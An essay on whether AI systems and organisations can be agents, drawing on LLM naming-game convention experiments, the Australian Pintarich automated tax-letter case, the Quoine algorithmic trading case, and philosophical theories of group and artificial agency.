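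Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), gave groups of language models a game with these payoffs. In the main experiment, 24 agents, all copies of the same model, chose from ten letters. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random to play. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' letters and the payoffs. No agent saw anyone else's games, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

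At first the agents rarely chose the same letter. Several letters were popular for a while, and then one became dominant. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15. The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

### Why M kept winning

Some letters won much more often than others, even though any letter would have worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues examined this in Llama 3.1 with only Q and M as options. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which could easily be chance. After one game, it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if the two players' letters had matched, and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if they hadn't.

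Agents began to treat the two letters differently in the third game. An agent that had lost with M against Q, and then with Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had lost with the letters in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up as agents meet one another, and the agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

The researchers call this a collective bias because an agent with no memory doesn't show it. The name slightly overstates the group's role, since they found the asymmetry by giving a single agent different histories. The bias was therefore in the individual, though not in its first move.

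The researchers then added agents that always gave the losing letter. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five of these among 24 were enough to overturn either letter, close to the 25% found in an earlier experiment with people. With Llama 3, one agent in 48 could overturn Q, but overturning M took six. With Llama 2, overturning M took 16 out of 24, a two-thirds majority. A Llama 3.1 group that started with everyone on Q moved to M without any such agents.

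### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been repeating their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. They also objected that the simulation makes agents keep the last word they matched on, so later matches on it are trivial.

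The original researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that if every pair stuck to its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. It adds that agents following a remembered script should have ignored the committed minority. The reply seems right about the reversals, which neither objection explains. The data leakage objection matters less for Lewis's purposes, since a person who has read about coordination games can still take part in a convention.

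*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reports a result that is harder to interpret. Agents chose from a list of ten names, and with five of the models they matched in all of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list. Perhaps each agent picked that name because it expected its partner to, as two people who have lost each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Or perhaps these models just tend to pick the first item, in which case the regularity wouldn't be a convention, just as eating and sleeping aren't, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation for every model, because the same study found that six committed agents among 24 could overturn an established name within 162 games.

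### Expecting something of Player 2

Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome that everyone expects, so their definition also requires expectations. But their prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and didn't mention a group. When they later asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. The moves in each agent's memory came from several different agents, so at most the agents had expectations about a single partner who didn't exist. In an earlier version of the experiment with people, some participants guessed that their partner had changed.

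This may matter less than it seems. A driver needn't have a view about British drivers in general, so long as she expects each oncoming car to keep left. Likewise, an agent that expects M from Player 2 expects it from everyone it meets, since each one is presented to it as Player 2. An interpretationist could also point out that an agent that adopts its partner's last letter is doing what a player would do if they expected the partner to repeat it.

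For a representationalist, agreement in the group is poor evidence that the models have expectations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces the live models with tables that list how likely a model is to pick each word after each history. With two letters and a memory of up to five games, there are only 1,365 possible histories. These tables are a small version of Block's lookup table, so Dennett's reply that nobody could build it doesn't apply here. Agents that follow a few simple rules also reach agreement in the older mathematical version of the naming game. These results show that the group would converge without expectations, but not that a live model has none.

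Two of Lewis's other conditions are also hard for the models to meet. A convention must have a real alternative, but Llama 3.1 agents couldn't keep to Q even when they all started with it, so it is doubtful that Q was a real alternative to M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, settling on M in 26 runs and Q in 14. A convention must also be common knowledge, which is impossible for an agent that doesn't know there is a group. Critics of Lewis have long doubted that people meet this condition either, so it would be unfair to fault only the models for failing it.

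One might also doubt that 24 copies of one model are a population. They share a trained network, which is not the same as sharing a lifeworld, and differ only in their memories. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) suggests that this needn't rule out a convention. It argues that a single person can have conventions that coordinate her past and future selves. For example, she might always leave her keys in the same bowl so that she will know where to look.

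On balance, the agents satisfy a relaxed version of Lewis's definition if we attribute expectations to them based on their behaviour, but the experiment gives us no independent reason to do so.

### A letter that names nothing

In the standard naming game, players agree on a name for an object. The prompt in this experiment mentioned no object and called the letters "actions". The agents came to use the same letter, but it didn't refer to anything.

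*Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) sets out what Lewis thought must be added. For a sentence to mean that it is raining, members of the population must ordinarily say it only when they believe it is raining, hearers must ordinarily come to believe this, and they must all expect one another to go on doing so. A player who receives an M in the naming game has nothing to believe, except perhaps that Player 2 picked M. A model's word "elm" may inherit its reference from a history of human use, but M has no such history as a move in this game.

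Lewis's example of a simple signalling system was the lanterns of Paul Revere's ride, one if the British came by land and two if by sea. A naming game with a similar structure would be a better test. One agent would see which of several situations held and send a signal, and the other would have to act on that signal alone. If the agents settled on a code, we could at least say what each signal stood for.

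### A mistake or only a cost

Lewis explains conventions by what people expect and prefer. Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Robert Brandom both require something else, a standard by which actions can be right or wrong. A driver may have to brake for a fallen tree or for a car on the wrong side of the road. Either could cause an accident, but only the other driver has done something wrong, and she can justifiably sound her horn at him.

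Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule entirely alone depends on this difference. His example was a diarist who writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns and can check it only against her own impression that it is right. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains Brandom's account, in which speakers keep score of one another. Someone who asserts that the shop is open takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles her to it and hold her to what follows from it.

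In the naming game, both players lose 50 points when their letters don't match. The prompt uses the word "PUNISHED" for this, but a player who keeps to the established letter loses as much as one who departs from it, so the penalty can't be a way of treating the departing player's letter as wrong. According to the supplement to the experiment, any letter on the list is a plausible output, and "a notion of error is undefined". The prompt asked for a reason after each choice, but the researchers capped the output at six tokens, which left almost no room for one, and no other agent would have received it anyway.

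*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, another study from August 2026, comes closer to letting the listener decide. One agent proposes a word, and the program prompts the other for a yes or no on adding it to its own list. If the listener answers yes, both agents drop all their other words. If it answers no, the program adds the word to the listener's list anyway. The answer affects what happens next, but "no" doesn't reject the word, because the people who wrote the program decided what "no" would do.

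Flint Ashery and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes accepted a loss to hurt their partner's score. The researchers took this to mean that the agents were treating a partner as an opponent. The behavior looks a little like punishment, but they don't connect it with the partner using the wrong letter.

Researchers could easily give the agents a chance to object by letting them message each other after a mismatch, in a version of the game with no penalty for mismatches. If the agents still corrected a partner who used the unusual letter, and the partner defended its choice or gave it up, the regularity would look much more like a norm. They might well do this, since language models correct people's use of words every day. A follower of Brandom would then ask whether the agents had taken on any commitments by objecting, which is the same dispute as in the Air Canada chatbot case.

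### Communication without an intending sender

Another tradition doesn't require the sender to intend anything. It goes back to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for many years Habermas's main opponent in social theory. Luhmann thought that society consists of communications rather than people or their actions. A communication, as Fenoglio explains, combines three selections: some information, a way of uttering it, and the receiver's understanding of it. The receiver has to distinguish the information from the fact that someone uttered it.

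Suppose a dinner guest remarks that it is nearly midnight, and the host takes this as a hint and fetches her coat. The guest may only have been surprised by the time. For Luhmann, the two have still communicated, because the host understood the remark in some way and responded to it. What the guest privately intended is not part of the communication.

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito applied this idea to algorithms and called it "artificial communication". If the receiver completes a communication, an algorithm can take part in one without understanding anything. Its output only has to be something people can't fully predict but can interpret. Esposito doesn't conclude that algorithms think, or that they are responsible for what they produce.

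Fenoglio adds Brandom's scorekeeping to this picture and calls the result asymmetric communication. Only humans decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and the output has no standing until a human takes it up. The conventions in the naming game are therefore stable patterns that could become norms only through people who oversee or evaluate the agents. Fenoglio says that an exchange between machines has no communicative standing if no person ever reads it or acts on it.

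This last step doesn't follow from Luhmann, who made the receiver's understanding essential but did not define it by who the receiver is. Fenoglio admits to departing from Luhmann and relies on Brandom instead. No experiment could refute the position, because Fenoglio holds that no behaviour, however sophisticated, could show that a machine has taken on a commitment. On this view, commitment depends on the machine's place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place. If they could, the asymmetry would depend partly on how we choose to treat machines, and calling it permanent would be odd.

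For machines that deal only with one another, the account does give a useful warning against reading too much into order. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents in a test had exchanged messages and acted together, but coordination alone does not show a joint intention. (Whether a group can be an agent in its own right comes up with the company.)

Luhmann and Esposito can easily say that machines communicate, because in their account communication doesn't require a sender who intends something. But for the same reason, a machine's communication is no evidence that it acts. On their view, the Air Canada chatbot communicated as soon as Moffatt understood its reply in some way, even if no human or machine meant the statement about the 90 days.

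## The Australian tax letter: whether a decision needs a mind

On Luhmann's account, a letter can communicate that a tax office has waived a debt even if nobody there meant to waive it. Whether the office has then waived the debt is a separate question, which the Federal Court of Australia had to answer in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had a letter that appeared to settle his tax bill. The officer who generated it had keyed some information into a computer and never read the letter.

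### A letter that nobody read

Pintarich had failed to file four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a bill for $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The law allows this if, for example, the office is satisfied that special circumstances make it fair. Pintarich said he had lost control of his property because of a long divorce.

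The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano noted at the time that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest, but Pintarich recalled him saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

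Celantano filled in some fields of a template letter, one of hundreds in the system. The computer generated the letter, which went out on 8 December under the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. It contained the sentence "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", gave 30 January 2015 as the deadline, and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest up to that date. Celantano could not explain in court how the words about interest had got into the letter. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax itself, so a reader would naturally think that the tax office was giving up nearly $318,000.

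Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on time. When his accountant asked about the interest in February, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the request. In May the office refused most of it and asked for another $344,604.90. It later wrote that it had issued the December letter in error. In 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and couldn't use it again to reach a less generous result.

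### A conclusion and an overt act

Justice Tracey first heard *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017) in the Federal Court of Australia. He called it "a most unusual application" and ruled against Pintarich. He thought the sum in the letter was more naturally read as the tax plus whatever interest would build up before the payment date. On appeal, all three judges instead read the letter as Pintarich had, but Pintarich still lost by two to one.

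The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive the interest required two things:

1. a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and
2. an outward act that expresses the conclusion.

Even on Pintarich's reading of the letter, the first requirement was missing, because Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000, and he went on considering the request for months. There was no sign that the Deputy Commissioner whose name was on the letter had considered it either. Celantano had decided to let Pintarich pay by the end of January, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

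The majority in Pintarich's case took the two conditions from a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The court had to decide whether it was too late to consider them. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, so the dispute was only about the outward act. The majority still thought the earlier judge had described decisions correctly in general, though they accepted that his description might not suit every issue.

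In the ordinary sense of "decide", the majority is clearly right. On Bratman's theory, an intention settles an open question, and Celantano had not yet settled whether to waive the interest. He sent the letter on purpose but did not mean to waive anything. But people can do things without meaning to, as when the man in Davidson's example turns on a light and unknowingly warns a burglar. They can also perform official acts by accident. For example, a player in a chess tournament who lets go of her bishop on the wrong square has made that move.

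The majority's result therefore depends on waiving a tax debt being different from moving a bishop in chess. There is good reason to think it is, because Parliament gave the power to waive interest to officials who are supposed to consider the taxpayer's circumstances, and nobody had finished considering Pintarich's. The statute requires the office to be "satisfied" of certain things before waiving interest, and there was no evidence that Celantano was. The majority noted that this might be a further ground for their conclusion but did not rely on it.

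### How the letter looked from outside

Justice Kerr, who dissented, agreed that a decision usually begins with a mental process, but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk, and staff became involved only if someone asked for a review. In his view, the law has to recognise that decisions can occur without any human mental input.

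Kerr asked instead whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job and had the authority to waive the interest, and in Kerr's view nothing had warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. But the office sent three more accounts before Pintarich paid, each showing that the interest was still growing. These are probably the best evidence against him on Kerr's test, though one would expect a debt to keep growing until the debtor pays.

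Under Kerr's test, not every official-looking letter is a decision. He gave the example of a tax demand from a dog catcher, which people can safely ignore. If the letter to Pintarich had offered to settle the whole debt for $839, Pintarich would presumably have had to ask whether the figure was a mistake.

Kerr thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if officials could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between its wording and their thoughts. A court order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, and the judge can correct the slip only because there is an order to correct. Kerr also imagined Celantano dictating a letter, getting back a faulty version and signing it without checking, and saw no difference between that and what had happened. He found it artificial that the office stood by the part of the letter about paying in January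 while disowning the part about interest.

The comparison with a judge's slip does not quite fit the facts as the majority saw them. A judge whose order contains the wrong figure has decided the case and recorded the decision badly, whereas the majority thought Celantano had not decided about the interest at all. Kerr replied that Pintarich's request about the interest was the only matter before Celantano, and that the payment plan arose from it. On that account, Celantano did make a decision, and the letter misreported it. Kerr could have reached the same result on this narrower ground, without his remarks about automation.

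The majority conceded that the outcome might look unfair and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters. But they thought such cases would be rare, and that an office would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect any conclusion. Celantano had notes from the time, so the court did not have to rely on his word alone. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials relied more on automated systems. His argument seems stronger, because the evidence is in the office's files, and a taxpayer with seven weeks to find $839,115.43 can't check them first.

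*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success, and calls the refusal a missed opportunity. A senior tax official agreed before senators that the letter looked bad and promised steps to make computer-generated letters reliable.

### Whether, whose and how binding

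The letter raises three separate questions: whether anyone made a decision, whose decision it was, and whether it bound them. The court ruled on the first.

The answer to the second would have been slightly odd even if Celantano had decided to waive the interest. He exercised his powers in the name of the Deputy Commissioner, so the decision would have been the Deputy Commissioner's, although the Deputy Commissioner had not thought about it. Even on the majority's view, then, the person who reaches the conclusion need not be the person whose decision it is. (Companies depend on similar arrangements, which the next case takes up.)

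As for the third, a decision can exist without binding anyone for long. If an official misunderstands the law or fails to give someone a fair hearing, a court can set the decision aside, but the decision may have practical effects until then. The tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision with errors of this kind, serious enough that the office was free to decide again. Instead, it argued that there had been no decision at all.

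A party can also be bound without having decided anything, much as Air Canada was liable for the chatbot's answer though no one at the airline had meant it. The appeal judges asked Pintarich's lawyer whether he wanted to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement Pintarich had relied on. The lawyer then tried to add both arguments, but the judges refused because he should have raised them at the trial, where the office might have presented other evidence. Kerr agreed, though he thought the arguments had some potential merit. So the court never ruled on what looks like Pintarich's most natural complaint, that the office should keep its word whether or not it had made a decision.

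### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

Contract law depends less on what the parties were thinking, because courts mostly judge agreement by outward signs. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the contracts arose between computer programs around midnight, with nobody watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, supplying most of the standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next six days the existing ones ran out. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, one of the currencies, could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

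The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program set its prices using other people's offers. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin each, when the going rate was about 0.04. It received more than 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

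Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible, so it argued that these contracts were void because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning. The four judges in the majority held that the parties had chosen to trade through programs, and that a contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer.

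The majority judged what B2C2 knew by what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect the firm, and had thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. So the trades stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

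In Pintarich, there was no decision because nobody had reached a conclusion. In Quoine, there were contracts even though nobody was thinking about the trades when they happened. Boonen's thoughts, going back to the year before, mattered only to whether the contracts could be undone. A manager who sets a cut-off score for credit in March is in a position similar to Boonen's when the program turns someone down in October. The Quoine ruling shows how a court can use her earlier knowledge to judge the later result, but it doesn't settle whether setting the score and refusing the applicant are one action.

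Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's search for the programmer's knowledge was artificial. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have had to conclude that they resulted from a serious error. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

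Mance and Kerr both ask how an event looks to reasonable outsiders. Yet Kerr would have held the tax office to the letter its computer produced, and Mance would have released the traders from the trades their computers made. The two views are compatible because the letter to Pintarich looked like an ordinary settlement, while the trades looked like a fault. Judging by how things look to outsiders therefore doesn't always favour the person who stands to gain from a machine's output.

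The majority in Quoine's case stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, but this is probably not the feature that matters. A language model with its random step turned off is also deterministic, at least in principle, yet no programmer has chosen its answers or could list them in advance. Boonen, by contrast, had typed the price of 10 bitcoin himself. The majority's approach could still apply to some such systems, because it also considers what the person running the program knew and does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mistake. It might cover a developer who knew that a trading system tended to exploit other people's errors and left it running for that reason, but it would be much harder to apply to one who had no idea what the system would do.

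### Making a program's output count

The ruling in Pintarich's case leaves open whether a fully automated system can make a decision. An official had the authority to decide but had not done so. The computer had only generated a letter, and nobody claimed it had considered the request. If the majority's two conditions applied to a system that handles a whole case without an official, none of its results would be decisions, which would be a problem for departments that issue such results in bulk.

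Parliament can avoid the difficulty by legislating that one thing counts as another, which is called deeming. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which provides for computer programs to make decisions that stand as an agency's own. This settles the first two questions by law, because there is a decision and it is the agency's. Nobody has to believe that the program reached a conclusion, just as an adoption order makes someone a child's parent without any claim about biology. If the decision is challenged, the reviewer still determines whether it stands.

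Both sides in Pintarich's case can cite these provisions. A supporter of the majority can argue that Parliament wouldn't need to deem a program's output a decision if it already was one, while Kerr's supporters can point out that lawmakers have plainly accepted decisions that no person thought about. Neither argument is conclusive, because lawmakers often add a provision simply to remove doubt.

Huggins mentions a 2017 list of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for federal agencies. A later review, in the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024), found 46 instances of legislation that authorise automated decisions, not all with safeguards. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme, found the scheme unlawful, strongly criticised this piecemeal approach to legislation and called for a single legal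 framework.

In October 2026 Australia still has no such framework. The government consulted the public on one between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and has since asked the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. The bill, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation and would give human officials the power to override the result. The government is unlikely to support it because it is developing its own safeguards, according to a report on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

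From 10 December 2026, agencies and businesses covered by the Privacy Act will have to be open about their use of automated decisions (MinterEllison, *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*, 2026). The new duty may help people find out that a program was involved, but it doesn't settle whether the program's output is a decision or whether an agency can go back on it.

Discretion is the hardest part to automate lawfully. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials preparing new laws that Senate committees will check whether a program would make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether it might apply fixed criteria to cases that someone should decide on their individual merits.

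A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would apparently allow more automation than earlier laws. According to Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, the automation could cover discretion, evaluative judgments and even the "formation of state of mind". If that is right, a program's output could replace an official's judgment that they are satisfied of something, which is close to what was missing in Pintarich's case. An agency would then find it harder to disown a result by arguing that nobody had reached a conclusion.

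But the law requires officials to be satisfied partly so that someone will consider the person's circumstances, and deeming doesn't make anyone do that. An interpretationist could reply that a good enough program does consider them, if the best way to predict its results is to treat it as weighing reasons. Deeming, however, would apply equally to a program that gave everyone the same answer.

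## The company as an agent: keeping, widening or dividing the definition

Courts treated companies as actors long before Australian law let a program's output count as an official's decision. A company can own land, sign a lease and be sued for breaking it. People talk the same way outside court when they say that a bank wants to expand or that an airline lied. This may be only shorthand for what directors and employees do. But if a company can hold a view that none of its members holds, then some agents have no single mind behind them, and a definition written for individual people was too narrow even before chatbots existed.

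The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies really are agents. He pointed to their organisation charts and rules for making decisions (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). When a manager with the authority to sign a lease signs one under those rules, the company has signed it too. Virginia Held added that a random collection of people can't be responsible as a group, but a group with a decision procedure can. By that standard, the language models that settled on a letter in the naming game were not a group agent, because they had no procedure for deciding together.

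### Three members, two conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact argument, which they set out at length in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a bank asks a committee of three whether to replace its credit-scoring program. The members agree that the bank should replace it if and only if both the old program turns away customers who would have repaid and the new one would do better. They vote as follows.

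| | Does the old program turn away good customers? | Would the new one do better? | Should the bank replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| George | Yes | No | No |
| Helen | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed the same problem in courts where several judges vote.

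The committee can vote on the conditions and accept what follows, which means replacing the program even though two of its three members oppose that. It can instead vote only on the conclusion and keep the program, but then it has to reject one of the majority's answers about the conditions.

The gap can be even wider. If the bank must also be able to afford the new program, and each member rejects a different one of the three conditions, then each condition passes by two votes to one. A committee that votes on conditions will therefore replace the program, though all three members think it shouldn't.

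In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of views if it must work for whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member the same weight, and settle every question in the same way, looking only at the votes on that question. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up at least one of the other requirements, and it often does so by letting its answers to some questions settle others.

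Companies rarely face all the questions at once. The bank might tell its regulator in March that the old program turns good customers away, tell its shareholders in June that the new one is better, and only then ask the committee whether to buy it. If the committee votes no, outsiders can fairly ask what has changed. Pettit thinks this sort of pressure forces a group to form a view of its own. It also makes the bank answerable, because others can hold it to what it said.

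The dilemma alone doesn't make the committee an agent, since a spreadsheet could take the votes on the conditions and print "replace". On List's definition, which Fourie summarises, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A bank has forecasts, targets and staff who carry out its decisions. List thinks such organisations really are agents, because social scientists can't make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as pursuing goals. Dennett defended attributing goals to the chess program in a similar way. A representationalist would want to know whether the forecasts and targets actually produce the bank's decisions, and with a company one can at least look for evidence of this in the minutes.

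### Employees and neurons

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) extends the argument to machines. He regards companies and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, and he tentatively defends the view that both might, under certain conditions, be responsible for what they do. In his view, an agent can consist of cells, people or electronics.

Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie considers the strongest objection to treating companies as agents. He argued that a company's acts always start with its members, and that the company only carries out and shapes what they intend. In his view, only people have beliefs and purposes in their own right. When we speak of a company's intentions, we are either drawing an analogy or, as the law often does, declaring that everyone should treat the company as if it had intentions.

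Someone could also accept List's view of companies without extending it to machines. Farah, George and Helen each meant something by their votes, so human intentions make up the bank's decision even when it matches none of them. No part of a language model means anything by its contribution. List could reply that no neuron means anything either, yet people are agents. That seems right, and it shows that a whole can have intentions when its parts have none. But it doesn't show that a language model is such a whole. The discursive dilemma doesn't show this either, because it starts from members who already have views.

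Suppose the bank replaces the committee's three members with three language models, which vote under the same rules. If List is right, the bank can still reach its own decision, provided that it still represents its situation and pursues its goals. If Velasquez is right, the only intentions behind the decision are now those of the people who set up the committee. Both could still accept that the bank is liable, since courts can hold a company liable without deciding what a company is.

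List and Pettit think an agent is fit to be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge which is which, and has control over what it does. An AI system might act on its own without meeting these conditions, and then perhaps nobody is responsible for the harm it causes. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, says he would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to take on the liability. The comment objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality, and that a liability agreement settles who is responsible only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. In Moffatt's case there were such grounds, and Air Canada had to pay without having made such an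 agreement.

### Keeping the word for systems that maintain themselves

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, finds a genuine tension between the engineers' use of "agent" and the philosophers'. One way to deal with it is to insist on a strict definition. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions, all of which an agent must meet:

1. **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
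2. **Normativity:** things can go well or badly for it by standards that arise from its own need to keep going.
3. **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them by those standards.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, benefits from sugar and is harmed by poison, and swims towards sugar. A hospital patient may benefit from being moved, but if a nurse moves them, the move isn't the patient's action because the patient isn't its source.

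On this view, a language model fails the first condition because people and machines keep it running, and what it writes does nothing to sustain it. It fails the second because its developers chose the standards it was trained to meet. It partly meets the third because, although it only responds to prompts, tools and memory let it prompt itself. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation, and a "library-that-talks". Its text looks purposeful because people with purposes wrote the training data and rated its output.

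Some of their evidence looks dated. They say that ChatGPT has no internal state and never realises it has made a mistake unless prompted, but researchers have since found internal states that hold a planned rhyme while a model writes the line, and coding agents change their approach when a test fails. This mainly affects the third condition. A model still has nothing at stake when it answers badly, whereas a bank that lends badly may fail.

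A company meets these criteria fairly well. It pays its staff and rent out of what it earns, and it has to adapt to its market to survive, though arguably the law, not the company, sets its boundary. It is less clear why staying in existence should matter so much to action. A hunger striker is acting even though she is harming her body. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that a person is also a web of habits and projects, and that an action can sustain this identity while it harms the body. But if such a web can count as a self that maintains itself, a program with a lasting memory might one day have such a self too. They accept that new forms of digital agency may be possible.

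Their definition leaves responsibility with people. They complain that calling a language model an agent "misplaces our own agency and responsibility". The definition works well when a company runs the system and sells the service. It is less helpful when a system does something that nobody intended or could have foreseen, because it establishes only that the system is not to blame.

### What is up to the cat

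The philosopher Maud van Lier offers a less biological way to keep the word strict. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, she reserves "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the example that it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

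Van Lier explains the idea with Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". An agent behaves in patterns that others can learn, but it can always depart from them. The later paper adds that an agent's actions depend on its history, abilities and environment, and change all three in turn. An agent can also form goals that nobody gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack other objects.

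Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think current LLM agents fall short because people still prescribe what they learn and how. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) similarly argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. A company's founders also give it objectives, but it can later pursue others. Nokia, for example, began as a pulp mill in 1865 and later made telephones.

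But the weather also follows patterns and departs from them, and nothing is up to the weather. As van Lier notes, a language model produces the same mixture by choosing tokens at random according to probabilities. So the phrase from Husserl doesn't explain what it means for something to be up to a system. Van Lier declines to say whether anything truly is up to a system, and counts a system as an agent if things appear to be up to it. This brings her closer to Dennett than her strict definition suggests.

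The word "agent" matters, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue, because it changes what people expect. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. They say that people rely on machines but don't trust them, and that a system that only resembles an agent still needs fail-safes. But being an agent doesn't make a system responsible. Van Lier wouldn't blame a cat for scratching the couch, though she would hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall.

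### Jan and the earthquake

Luciano Floridi widened the definition instead. In 2023 he described language models as agency without intelligence, because they can act successfully without understanding anything. In a 2004 paper, he and Jeff Sanders had called a system an agent if it initiates a change in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They wrote that by this definition "there is no difference between Jan [a human being] and an earthquake". Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause", and that all the explanation has to come from adjectives such as "moral" or "rational".

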